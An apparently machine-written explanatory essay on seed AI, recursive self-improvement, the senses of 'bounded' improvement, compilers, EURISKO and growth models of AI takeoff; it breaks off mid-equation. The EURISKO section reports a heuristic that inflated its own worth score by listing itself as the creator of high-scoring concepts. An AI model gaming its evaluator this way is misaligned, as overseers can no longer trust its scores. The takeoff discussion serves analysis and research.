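# Must a Seed AI Change Its Own Optimiser or Hardware to Take Off? Bounded and Unbounded Self-Improvement

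## What a seed AI is and which of its parts it could change

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence built to improve itself repeatedly, from modest ability to far greater ability. The idea comes up mostly in debates about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which may be fast or slow. If a machine can make better machines, the pace of progress no longer depends only on people, and what the machine can change about itself matters a great deal.

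The argument is older than the term and goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Good (1966) gave a fuller version in an essay that most writers date to 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Today the phrase covers any accelerating growth of AI capability that comes from AI improving AI, even if that growth stays finite.

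Good considered the conclusion certain, but his reasoning that a better designer makes a better machine doesn't establish how much better the machine will be. If each generation adds less improvement than the one before, the machines can keep improving forever without becoming remarkable.

Good imagined machines that design machines, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, imagined a program that works on itself. In the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had coined the term "seed AI" and described an AI that understands its source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology.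 This early description mentions hardware only as a possible limit on self-improvement, and Yudkowsky expected the AI to get a long way on the chips it already had.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) shortened the definition to an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement", and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) repeated it almost word for word. Recursive self-improvement, the most important part of that definition, means that an AI improves the process that improves AI, so that one gain helps to produce the next. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) likewise distinguishes it from ordinary self-improvement on the grounds that the system becomes better at improving itself.

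The 2002 text also distinguishes weakly from strongly self-improving processes. In a weak process, an outside improver of constant ability works on a stock of material whose pieces reinforce one another. Human culture is an example, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire while people's brains stay much the same. A weak process can still be fast, and culture has grown roughly exponentially. In a strong process, the improvements act directly on the improver's intelligence, and a seed AI is supposed to be of this kind. However, Yudkowsky expected that human programmers would do nearly all the improving early on, and that an AI responsible for only a few small components of itself would gain little from its own upgrades.

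Later usage added the condition that the system improve itself without human help. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, describes a system that rewrites its source code "without human intervention". Yudkowsky's definition had left room for people in the early stages.

### The dispute over Claude

In December 2025 and January 2026, an online discussion applied the old definition to a current system, Anthropic's language model Claude. One side held that Claude was already a seed AI. Anthropic trains it partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which the model criticises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the criticisms feed into its further training. On this view, a better Claude writes better criticisms, which train a still better Claude, so the loop fits the definition even if it is slow.

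Some commenters questioned the evidence, saying that language models had been improving quickly anyway because people kept scaling them up and working on them, and that nobody had shown that taking part made Claude improve faster. Another commenter objected on principle that a system is not a seed AI if its interventions are bounded in efficacy, meaning roughly that the total gain stays below a ceiling however often the system repeats them. The commenter thought gradient updates (the small numerical corrections that make up training) seem to be bounded. The commenter gave a system rewriting its own optimiser and designing better GPUs as examples of unbounded changes, and allowed that AI had done a little of this in the past few years.

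A third participant also denied that the loop was recursive, but for a different reason. In this participant's view, learning to correct its own mistakes makes a model smarter but does not affect the process that trained it. The skill would affect that process if the model used it for AI research or to make computers multiply matrices faster. The defender of Claude's status replied that recursion comes in degrees, and doubted that anyone knew how close existing models were to full recursion.

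The two objections are easy to confuse. One is about which part of the system a change affects, and it separates gradient updates from changes to optimisers and chips. The other is about whether a change affects whatever produces the next change, regardless of which part that is.

The same ambiguity had appeared more than twenty years earlier. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, had contrasted two kinds of self-modification. In the first, like the human brain's, only higher-level habits of learning change and the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed. In the second, a brain could add new neurotransmitters or rebuild itself molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, replied that the first kind seemed to match weak self-improvement and the deeper changes strong self-improvement. This reply distinguishes weak from strong by which parts change. But his definition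 of strong self-improvement is about feedback on the improver, and an AI could meet it without changing its low-level learning algorithm, provided that what it learned made it better at improving itself.

### Training, weights and the optimiser

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next fragment of text. Its weights are the numbers, many billions in a large model, that determine what the function computes. Training is the search for good values for these weights.

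The search goes in small steps. A computer runs the model on some examples and calculates a loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. A gradient update shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form,

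$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. Suppose a model has one weight, now at 3, and the loss is $(\theta-1)^2$. The loss is 4 and the gradient is $2(3-1)=4$. With a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6, and the loss drops to 2.56. After many repetitions the weight closes in on 1, where this particular loss has nothing more to give. Something like that picture probably lies behind the intuition that gradient updates are bounded, though a real training programme can change the loss and the examples as it goes.

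The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula above is gradient descent, the simplest optimiser. Adam, a widely used one, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. A gradient update applies the optimiser's rule once, while rewriting the optimiser changes the rule for every later update.

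When a model trains on its own outputs, as in Constitutional AI, it supplies the examples or the scores, but the calculation that updates its weights stays the same.

### The parts of a present-day system

The weights and optimiser are two of a seed AI's many parts. The table lists the parts roughly in order, from those that can be changed in seconds to those that require factories to change.

| Part | What it is | What changing it involves |
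|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The answers, code or plans that the model produces | Generating, criticising and revising them; the system itself stays the same |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model that make it an agent | Editing ordinary text and software |
| Weights | The numbers that settle what the model computes | Running more gradient updates |
| Training data and evaluator | The examples, and whatever decides that a change is an improvement, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a reward model or a person | Writing or filtering examples, setting new tasks or building a better judge, and then training again |
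| Optimiser | The algorithm that adjusts the weights during training | Writing a new update rule and trying it out in training runs |
| Architecture | The layout of the computation in which the weights sit | Redesigning the layout, and usually training a new model from the start |
| Low-level chip code | The programs that tell a chip how to carry out steps such as matrix multiplication | Rewriting them to run faster while the results stay the same |
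| Chip design | The circuit plan of an accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU or TPU | Drawing and checking a new circuit, then waiting for a factory to make it |
| Chip manufacture | The plants, machines and materials that turn a plan into chips | Building or refitting equipment in the physical world |

Most current work on self-improving systems concerns the upper rows. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts agents by whether they update the model's weights or the scaffold, and *SIA* (2026) presents a system that uses both kinds of update as separate ways to improve.

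The evaluator differs from the other parts in the table because "improvement" has no meaning without one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) says a system improves itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, with "better" defined by some evaluator. Changing the evaluator can therefore affect which later changes the system keeps, even if every other part stays the same.

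The table omits the number of chips. A system can run on more hardware without anyone redesigning anything, and Yudkowsky listed this among the advantages of AIs over brains. By his figures, cranial capacity relative to body size tripled over the five million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, and prefrontal volume doubled relative to what one would expect in a primate with a brain our size. Together, these changes increased prefrontal capacity sixfold relative to primates. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows by the same factor in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might not need to wait, since new funding could buy it hundreds of times as much computing power at once. An AI that earns money for its developer can therefore contribute to its own growth without designing any part of a chip.

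People who agree that some kinds of change are bounded disagree about where in the table to draw the line. The commenter on Claude put gradient updates on the bounded side. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) draws the line one step higher, arguing that frozen weights plausibly cap what any scaffold can achieve, so unbounded improvement needs new weights or a new architecture, together with an evaluation that develops alongside them. The commenter offered optimisers and GPUs as examples and did not say they were the only ones. The claim that a seed AI must change one or the other is therefore stronger than the commenter's, but it can be tested.

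### Two senses of "optimiser"

People also use "optimiser" loosely for whatever makes a system better, which is much broader than Adam. For a present-day AI, that means the researchers, code, data, experiments and compute used to improve it. "Improvement process" is a clearer name for this broader sense. The claim that a seed AI must rewrite its own optimiser means something quite different in each sense.

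If "optimiser" means the training algorithm, such as Adam, the claim is bold. It implies that an AI could not take off if it redesigned its architecture, wrote its own training data, invented better tests and ran the experiments, but left the training algorithm and the chips unchanged. That might be true, but defending it requires a specific reason why those two parts matter and the others do not.

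If "optimiser" means the improvement process, the claim is almost true by definition, because recursive self-improvement is improvement of the improvement process. The claim then needs no evidence, but it also doesn't rule out any row of the table in advance, since a change to any part may qualify if it makes the next round go better. An argument equivocates if it relies on this wide sense to be plausible and on the narrow sense to reach its conclusion.

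Gradient updates can make a model better at a task with or without improving the process that builds its successor. Suppose a model writes the training code for its successor, and a round of ordinary updates makes it write better code. The optimiser, Adam, hasn't changed, but the improvement process has improved because the model's weights are part of it. Now suppose the same number of updates, with the same optimiser, makes a model better at limericks, which play no part in building its successor. The improvement process hasn't improved. Both cases use gradient updates to change the weights, so a test based only on which part changed cannot distinguish them.

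Recent surveys have moved towards the wide sense. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) takes as its defining question whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) contrasts applying a fixed update recipe with searching over the updater itself. It also mentions a case that fits both the narrow and wide senses, in which learned optimisers, themselves neural networks, start with random weights, train one another and speed up their own training as they get better.

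### Building a successor

The older definitions describe an AI that edits its own code, while Good's machine designs a different machine. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* follows Good in describing agents that each create a successor. For the question of takeoff, building a successor counts as self-improvement.

The difference between changing itself and building a successor is smaller for an AI than for an animal. An AI could overwrite the file of weights it is running from, or it could copy the file, train the copy and hand its work over to it. The same training produces the same model either way, so the only difference is whether the old version still exists. A new architecture usually requires a new model anyway. The choice can affect how long a generation takes, how easily people can undo a mistake and whether the new system keeps the old one's goals. It does not affect whether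 gains build on one another, which depends on whether the better system takes over the work of producing the next.

However, handing over to a successor does not guarantee growth. J. S. Hall asks the reader to assume that humans can, given enough time, create an artificial intellect equal to a human one. That intellect could then create another at the same level, and so on, but it would not follow that either it or its human makers could improve themselves without limit.

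## What it means for an improvement to be bounded

People call self-improvement "bounded" in at least five senses, so the phrase "bounded in efficacy", from the discussion about Claude, is ambiguous. A change can be bounded in one sense and unbounded in another.

### Five meanings of "bounded"

The plainest meaning is a ceiling on total gain. Suppose a system makes the same kind of change again and again while everything else about it stays fixed, and let $g_i$ be the gain in ability from the $i$-th change. That kind of change has a ceiling if there is a number $C$ such that

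$$g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n \le C \quad \text{for every } n.$$

In the earlier example of a single weight moving from 3 towards 1, the loss started at 4 and could not go below 0, so no number of updates could reduce it by more than 4.

A limit on the gain per step is a much weaker condition. It requires each $g_i$ to stay below some fixed number but lets the sum grow without limit. A wall built at one brick a minute, for example, has no maximum length. Gradient updates are kept small because a large step can overshoot, but this doesn't mean that training as a whole can't achieve much. Even gains that shrink towards zero can add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number, although it needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 1.

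An improver may also have only a fixed set of changes to choose from. A program that tunes a database by switching twenty settings on or off has about a million combinations to try, and once it has found the best one, it can't improve the database any further. Any finite set of options implies a ceiling, since some option must be the best, but that ceiling can be extremely high. A model with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Training it therefore has a ceiling too, but nobody knows how capable the best setting would be.

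*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* bases its main distinction on the evaluator. It defines bounded self-refinement as improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement as changing both the system and the criteria or machinery by which it improves. By this definition, nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys study the bounded kind. If a model trains on 500 fixed programming tests, the tests can't measure further improvement once it passes them all. A proof checker is also fixed but has no such limit, because there is always another theorem to prove under the same rules. Being able to change the evaluator doesn't guarantee progress, because a system could make its tests easier instead of getting better at them.

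The fifth meaning concerns only where the process ends up. In *Sparks of RSI?*, an online discussion of agents that improve themselves in loops, a commenter wrote that a process shouldn't count as recursive self-improvement unless it eventually goes far beyond modern civilisation. By this test, an AI that doubled its own research speed three times and then stopped would be bounded, whatever it had changed to get there. The person who started the discussion compared this to ignoring sparks because they aren't wildfires. The commenter answered that most sparks never start a wildfire, and that the one to watch was the automation of routine AI research. That may be good advice, but nobody can apply the test to a change when they make it, because the outcome depends on what happens afterwards.

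### Why the ceiling on total gain matters most

The claim about seed AIs is that some kinds of change can't produce a takeoff however often the system repeats them. Only a ceiling on total gain could support that claim. A limit on the gain from each step isn't enough, and a fixed set of changes or a fixed evaluator matters only if it leads to a low enough ceiling. The outcome test, which calls a change bounded if it doesn't lead to a takeoff, would make the claim circular. From here on, "bounded in efficacy" means that the total gain from a kind of change stays below a ceiling, with all else held fixed.

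If one kind of change reaches a ceiling while all else is held fixed, the ceiling can be attributed to that kind of change, but a different change may raise it. For example, if training against one exam levels off at 90 points, the same training method may go further with a harder exam or a larger model. Two kinds of change that each have a ceiling when used alone might therefore have none when a system alternates between them. Whether a ceiling remains depends on how much each round adds to the next.

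Whether an improvement is bounded also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a long task, and each round of training halves that rate. Its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, then 99.75%, and can never gain more than one percentage point. But the average number of steps before a mistake goes from 100 to 200 to 400, and keeps doubling without limit. If the model's job is to run experiments that take thousands of steps, the second measure is the relevant one.

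### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a chip runs. An optimising compiler also rearranges the machine code to make it faster, without changing what the program computes. A compiler is itself a program, so an optimising compiler can make itself faster by compiling its own source code. Repeating this doesn't produce better and better compilers, because the faster compiler still translates the same source code into the same machine code.

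An old compiler that does no optimising compiles the source code of a good optimising compiler. The result applies all the good optimisations to whatever it compiles, but it runs slowly because the old compiler produced its machine code. This slow version then compiles the same source and produces a fast version. When the fast version compiles the source again, it produces an exact copy of itself, because both versions perform the same translation and running faster adds no new optimisations.

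A working compiler should produce the same files however it was itself compiled, and GCC, a widely used compiler, has a test for this. *Makefile Targets*, a page in the GCC manual, describes a command that compares the second and third stages of the build. If GCC improved itself in the third stage, it would fail the test.

Suppose a compiler searches for optimisations until a deadline, and the speed-up it finds is proportional to how much it searches. If the original finds a 20% speed-up, the faster version can search 20% more and finds 24%. The next finds 24.8%, and later versions approach 25% without reaching it. The process is recursive, because each gain helps produce the next, but its limit is low. Yampolskiy describes a similar pattern for compilers applied to themselves, with a gain of perhaps 20% on the first application, 3% on the second and eventually zero, though these numbers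 are only illustrative.

In a 1999 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky wrote that extra speed would only have helped one simple self-improving program reach the same results sooner, whereas it changed Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, qualitatively. A faster chess program can look further ahead in the same time and so find better moves, but better moves did not help anyone design the next Deep Blue.

### EURISKO

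A compiler of this kind can't add to its own list of optimisations. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, could revise the rules it worked by.

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program of Lenat's called AM (Automated Mathematician). Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "study extreme examples". By modifying and combining concepts, AM arrived at numbers, arithmetic, primes and a version of Goldbach's conjecture. After about 200 discoveries, it began to find fewer good concepts and produced such things as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat thought the heuristics were to blame, because he had written them for sets and AM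 was now working on number theory. Adding new heuristics by hand raised the share a little.

EURISKO was meant to do that job itself. Lenat stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a set of labelled slots, one of which held a score for its worth. This let heuristics operate on heuristics, so a rule about when to generalise an idea could generalise another rule, or itself.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. The program began with 146 concepts from the game and simulated about 10,000 battles over several weeks. Most human players built about twenty agile ships with very large guns. EURISKO's fleet had ninety-six ships, most of them slow, cheap and heavily armoured, and it won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version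 only about a week beforehand. Some of EURISKO's heuristics were general enough to carry over, and it won again.

EURISKO didn't go on improving from there. Yudkowsky's explanation in 1999 was that it had a limited set of heuristics, which applied to a limited set of problems and could achieve only a limited set of improvements. Revised heuristics might find those improvements faster, but they couldn't find new kinds. If so, EURISKO was still confined to a fixed set of changes even though it could edit its own rules. AM may have had a similar problem, since its supply of easy discoveries could run out. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) attributes much of AM's apparent creativity to the way Lenat encoded mathematics, which meant that random changes to small programs often produced something meaningful.

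Access to the evaluator also caused trouble. Lenat once noticed that a new heuristic's worth kept rising, and found that the heuristic did nothing useful. It looked for concepts with high scores and entered its own name as their creator. By the survey's definition, a system that alters its own standards is moving towards open-ended self-improvement, but this change raised a score without improving anything else.

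EURISKO's tournament wins were public, but most of what people know about how it achieved them comes from Lenat. He ran the program overnight, returned each morning to encourage promising ideas and weed out mistakes, and divided the credit for the first win 60/40 in his own favour. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* cites a 1987 criticism by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued that EURISKO depended heavily on its user to judge results and prune bad heuristics. For decades, outsiders could not check these accounts. When the forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* appeared in 2009, Lenat had not released the source code and its author knew of no replication. Even after reading Lenat's detailed papers, the poster was unsure what the program's main loop looked like. Enthusiasts found the code in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death, and *Doug Lenat's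 source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that someone has since run it almost unchanged. Running the program does not by itself reproduce the Traveller result or measure how EURISKO's rate of improvement fell. Johnson gives no figure for EURISKO comparable to AM's falling share of good concepts.

EURISKO is a difficult case for the view that whether self-improvement is bounded depends on how deep a part of itself a system can change. It could change the rules it used to make new rules, which is about as close to rewriting the improver as a program of its time could come, yet its gains still faded.

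### Gains that grow with the size of the problem

We can also separate modest improvements from radical ones by how they scale with problem size. A constant-factor gain is the same at every size, as when a chip that runs twice as fast halves the time for both small and large jobs. Other gains grow with the problem. If one method of sorting a list of $n$ items takes about $n^2$ steps and another takes $n \log_2 n$, the second is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million.

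Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction between linear and fundamental improvements, and improvements whose gains grow may seem to be the ones that count as unbounded. By that standard, a better GPU is a modest improvement, although the original commenter gave it as an example of an unbounded change. If a problem takes $2^n$ steps, a chip that is a thousand times faster increases the largest manageable $n$ by only about ten.

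In October 2026, AI produced a gain of the growing kind on one of the most studied problems in computer science. In 3-SAT, the task is to set $n$ variables to true or false so that every clause on a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of up to three variables or their negations. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that any algorithm needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. In other words, cleverness could shrink the exponent by a constant factor and no more. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives the new running time, when the number of clauses is at most proportional to $n$, as

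$$2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where the $O$ hides a constant multiplier. Dividing the exponent by $\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually beats any constant factor, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows without limit. It grows very slowly, though. Using logarithms to base 2, it equals 4 when $n$ is 65,536, and to reach 8, $n$ must be about 18 billion billion. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, call the algorithms "slightly subexponential".

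Because of its hidden constants, Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm beats the best older ones only on enormous problems. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that for general 3-SAT, even after several improvements, the problem would need about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ variables. The observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms. Better constants would not make the method practical, since Majdoddin also showed, in a model that keeps only the main term of the running time, that no algorithm of the same "grid" type can win below about $2^{6000}$ variables. Both of the original papers state that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

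So this gain grows without bound as problems get larger, but it has no practical use at any problem size a computer will ever handle. It has been useful to theorists. Strassle showed that the saving carries over, slightly weakened, to a very broad class of computations. But it doesn't shorten any training runs, and even a practical version would speed up AI research only where researchers were waiting for a 3-SAT solver to finish, as they might be when checking a chip design.

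A constant-factor gain can speed up more than one round of improvement. If a model finds a way to multiply matrices 20% faster, the gain is useful even if it doesn't grow with the size of the matrices, because it shortens the training of the next model and the one after that.

### Ceilings on any software

Yampolskiy lists many possible limits on self-improving software. Some are certainly real, but many are too far away to matter to a takeoff, or they apply equally to every part a system might change.

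The speed of light and quantum noise limit how fast matter can compute, and no redesign can get around those limits. Yampolskiy grants that we are obviously far from running out of matter to build computers with. A project may run short of chips or electricity much sooner, but more factories and power stations can relieve those shortages.

Some mathematical ceilings are just as firm. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Checkers has a different kind of ceiling, because people have solved the game and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. Both limits apply only to particular problems, so a system that plays perfect checkers may still be able to improve at chemistry. The limits of computability also apply to human researchers, so those limits don't imply that an AI must stay near the human level.

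*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a more general result of this sort. Under certain modelling assumptions, a system that revises itself a finite number of times stays within the same "computational layer", and would need something like an outside oracle to leave it. The survey concludes that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. That is correct, but a takeoff only requires going from human-level AI to something far beyond it, and the result doesn't rule out doing that within a single layer. A system that rewrites its optimiser or gets a new GPU also stays in the same layer, so the result can't explain why those changes should avoid a limit that applies to gradient updates.

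Other limits depend on conjectures. Yampolskiy argues that if certain classes of problem differ in difficulty, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and better solutions will have to come from more hardware. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ in this way, but nobody has proved it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture too, and Brunner and colleagues count hundreds if not thousands of results that relied on it. Yampolskiy's conclusion about hardware also doesn't follow, because a better approximation algorithm can improve the answers on the same hardware.

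Matt Mahoney derived a bound on how much information a program can gain through repeated self-improvement. If a program writes an improved successor, which writes another, and so on, anyone who has the first program and the number $n$ can reconstruct the $n$-th by running the process. Writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so a million generations add at most about 20 bits of information. Yampolskiy infers that very little gain in knowledge is possible in practice. However, $\log n$ grows without limit, and the bound assumes that nothing comes in from outside, whereas an AI that runs experiments keeps receiving new information. The bound also measures the length of a description, which is a poor guide to ability. A very short program can contain the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play, and given enough time it would play perfectly.

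Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has an interesting property, such as being intelligent. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness. These theorems would obstruct a seed AI that required a proof before every change. They don't stop a system that tests each change and keeps the better version, although such a system can make mistakes.

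Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, then modifies itself so that it can. The modification could have been part of its solution, so the program could already solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything the program could learn to solve, and the same reasoning would show that a student who can't read could never learn to.

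The difficulty of judging improvements is much closer to present practice. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and how a system could test for intelligence above its own level. This problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. Timing two programs shows which is faster, and a proof checker can verify a proof that its programmers could never have found. Choosing between two research plans that will take years to produce results is much harder, and a system that can't tell which plan is better has no reliable way to improve at planning.

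## When repeated improvements accelerate, fade or level off

How far and how fast a self-improvement loop goes depends heavily on how the gains change from round to round and how long each round takes, not just on whether the loop has a ceiling.

### Four loops that start with a 10% gain

Suppose four AI systems each start with an ability of 1 and improve by 10% in the first round. The first system's percentage gain halves every round (10%, 5%, 2.5%). The second's is 10% divided by the round number (10%, 5%, 3.3%). The third's stays at 10%, and the fourth's rises by 10 percentage points each round (10%, 20%, 30%). Gains compound, so the first system's ability after two rounds is 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155.

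| Gain in round *n* | Ability after 10 rounds | Ability after 100 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, halving each round | 1.21 | 1.21 | Levels off near 1.21 |
| 10% divided by *n* | 1.33 | 1.67 | No ceiling, but ever slower |
| 10% | 2.59 | About 13,800 | Exponential |
| 10% times *n* | 67 | About 4 × 10⁷¹ | Faster than exponential |

The first system's ability has an upper limit because its percentage gains never add up to more than 20. The second system can keep improving indefinitely because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. It doubles its ability after about 620 rounds, but needs about 640,000 to double it again and six billion to reach ten times its starting level. At one round a day, reaching that tenfold level would take more than 16 million years.

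A loop with no ceiling doesn't necessarily grow explosively, and explosive growth doesn't have to continue forever. If the third system stopped improving after 100 rounds, its ceiling would be about 13,800 times its starting ability, and few people would call that a failed takeoff. So anyone who argues that a kind of change can't produce a takeoff because it is bounded has to show that the ceiling is low.

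### A growth law with three regimes

The table fixes each gain in advance by the number of the round. In recursive self-improvement, the gain depends on how able the system has become. The standard way to model this is a differential equation, an equation for how fast something changes at each moment:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{k}$$

Here $A$ is ability, $t$ is time and $dA/dt$ is the rate at which ability rises. The constant $c$ scales this rate, and $k$ measures how strongly the rate depends on current ability. Doubling ability doubles the rate if $k$ is 1, less than doubles it if $k$ is below 1, and more than doubles it if $k$ is above 1.

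In the next table, every system starts at $A = 1$ with $c = 0.1$ per year, so each initially grows at 10% a year.

| *k* | Years to double | Years to reach 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9,990 | Steady (linear) growth |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 612 | Grows as the square of time |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 99.5 | Grows as the tenth power of time |
| 1 | 6.9 | 69 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 49.9 | Infinite after 100 years |
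| 2 | 5 | 9.99 | Infinite after 10 years |

Below $k = 1$, ability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. At exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Above 1, the growth rate rises with ability, and the equation produces singular growth, which passes every finite level before some finite date. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give that date for a system that starts at ability $A_0$ as

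$$t^* = \frac{A_0^{\,1-k}}{c\,(k-1)}$$

For a process that grows faster than the law requires, this is the latest possible date.

Hardly anyone expects a real system to reach infinite ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats a singularity much as physicists do, as a sign that the model must stop fitting before that point. The model could still fit well over a large range of ability.

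No value of $k$ makes ability level off. Even at $k = -1$, where a more able system makes slower progress, ability goes on growing as the square root of time. To get a ceiling, the equation needs an extra term that is small at first and eventually cancels the growth. The simplest example is logistic growth,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the ceiling. When ability is at 1% of $K$, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, so the early part of the curve gives little hint of where it will end.

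#### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put much the same idea in words in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes optimisation power as the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard the system is to make smarter by applying effort. Bostrom expected optimisation power to climb quickly after what he called the crossover, when most of that effort comes from the system itself.

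According to the guide, the ratio is true by definition, so any forecast has to come from assumptions about effort and recalcitrance. Suppose effort is proportional to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, the ratio becomes the growth law with $k = 1$ and growth is exponential. Hoffman works out two other cases in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, $k$ is 2 and growth is singular. If recalcitrance is proportional to intelligence, $k$ is 0 and progress is steady.

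Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reached a similar conclusion, assuming outside researchers contribute constant effort. When recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement approaches a fixed limit, and he saw no intelligence explosion in that case. He suggested, plausibly, that recalcitrance might rise because a system finds the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for the rest. But if recalcitrance rose only as the square root of intelligence, $k$ would be 0.5 and progress would still speed up in absolute terms, though not in percentage terms.

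### Adding up the feedback paths

A single exponent does not show the steps by which one improvement leads to another. The guide to Bostrom's book gives an example of a feedback loop that is real but has almost no effect. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching. They would save 0.05% of their time, so Google would make its next improvements about 1.0005 times as fast.

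Economists measure such links by their elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. The elasticity of Google's productivity with respect to its search engine would be about 0.005. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use elasticities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to work out when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration. This means that the growth rate rises as the technology advances, while outside inputs such as human labour and chips stay fixed.

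In their basic model, $A$ stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. It affects its own rate of improvement by two paths. Past progress can directly make further progress easier or, more often, harder, because the easy ideas are gone. Efficiency also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does better research. To find the strength of a path, one multiplies the elasticities along it, and to find the total, one adds up the paths. Acceleration requires that

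$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{A \to C} \times \varepsilon_{C \to \dot A} > 1$$

where $C$ is AI capability, $\dot A$ is shorthand for $dA/dt$, and each $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of one link. The total on the left does the same job as $k$ in the growth law.

In an invented example, the direct elasticity is 0.6, so 1% more efficiency raises the rate of improvement by 0.6% without any help from better AI. The same 1% also raises capability by 0.8%, and each 1% of added capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.4%. The indirect path through capability therefore adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, for a total of 0.92, and growth gradually fades. If AI becomes more useful for research and that 0.4% rises to 0.6%, the indirect path adds 0.48. The total is then 1.08 and growth accelerates, although no single link has an elasticity above 1.

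A single link of zero makes a whole path worthless, as with the model that got better at limericks.

Ord shows how the same condition comes out of a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, in which

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

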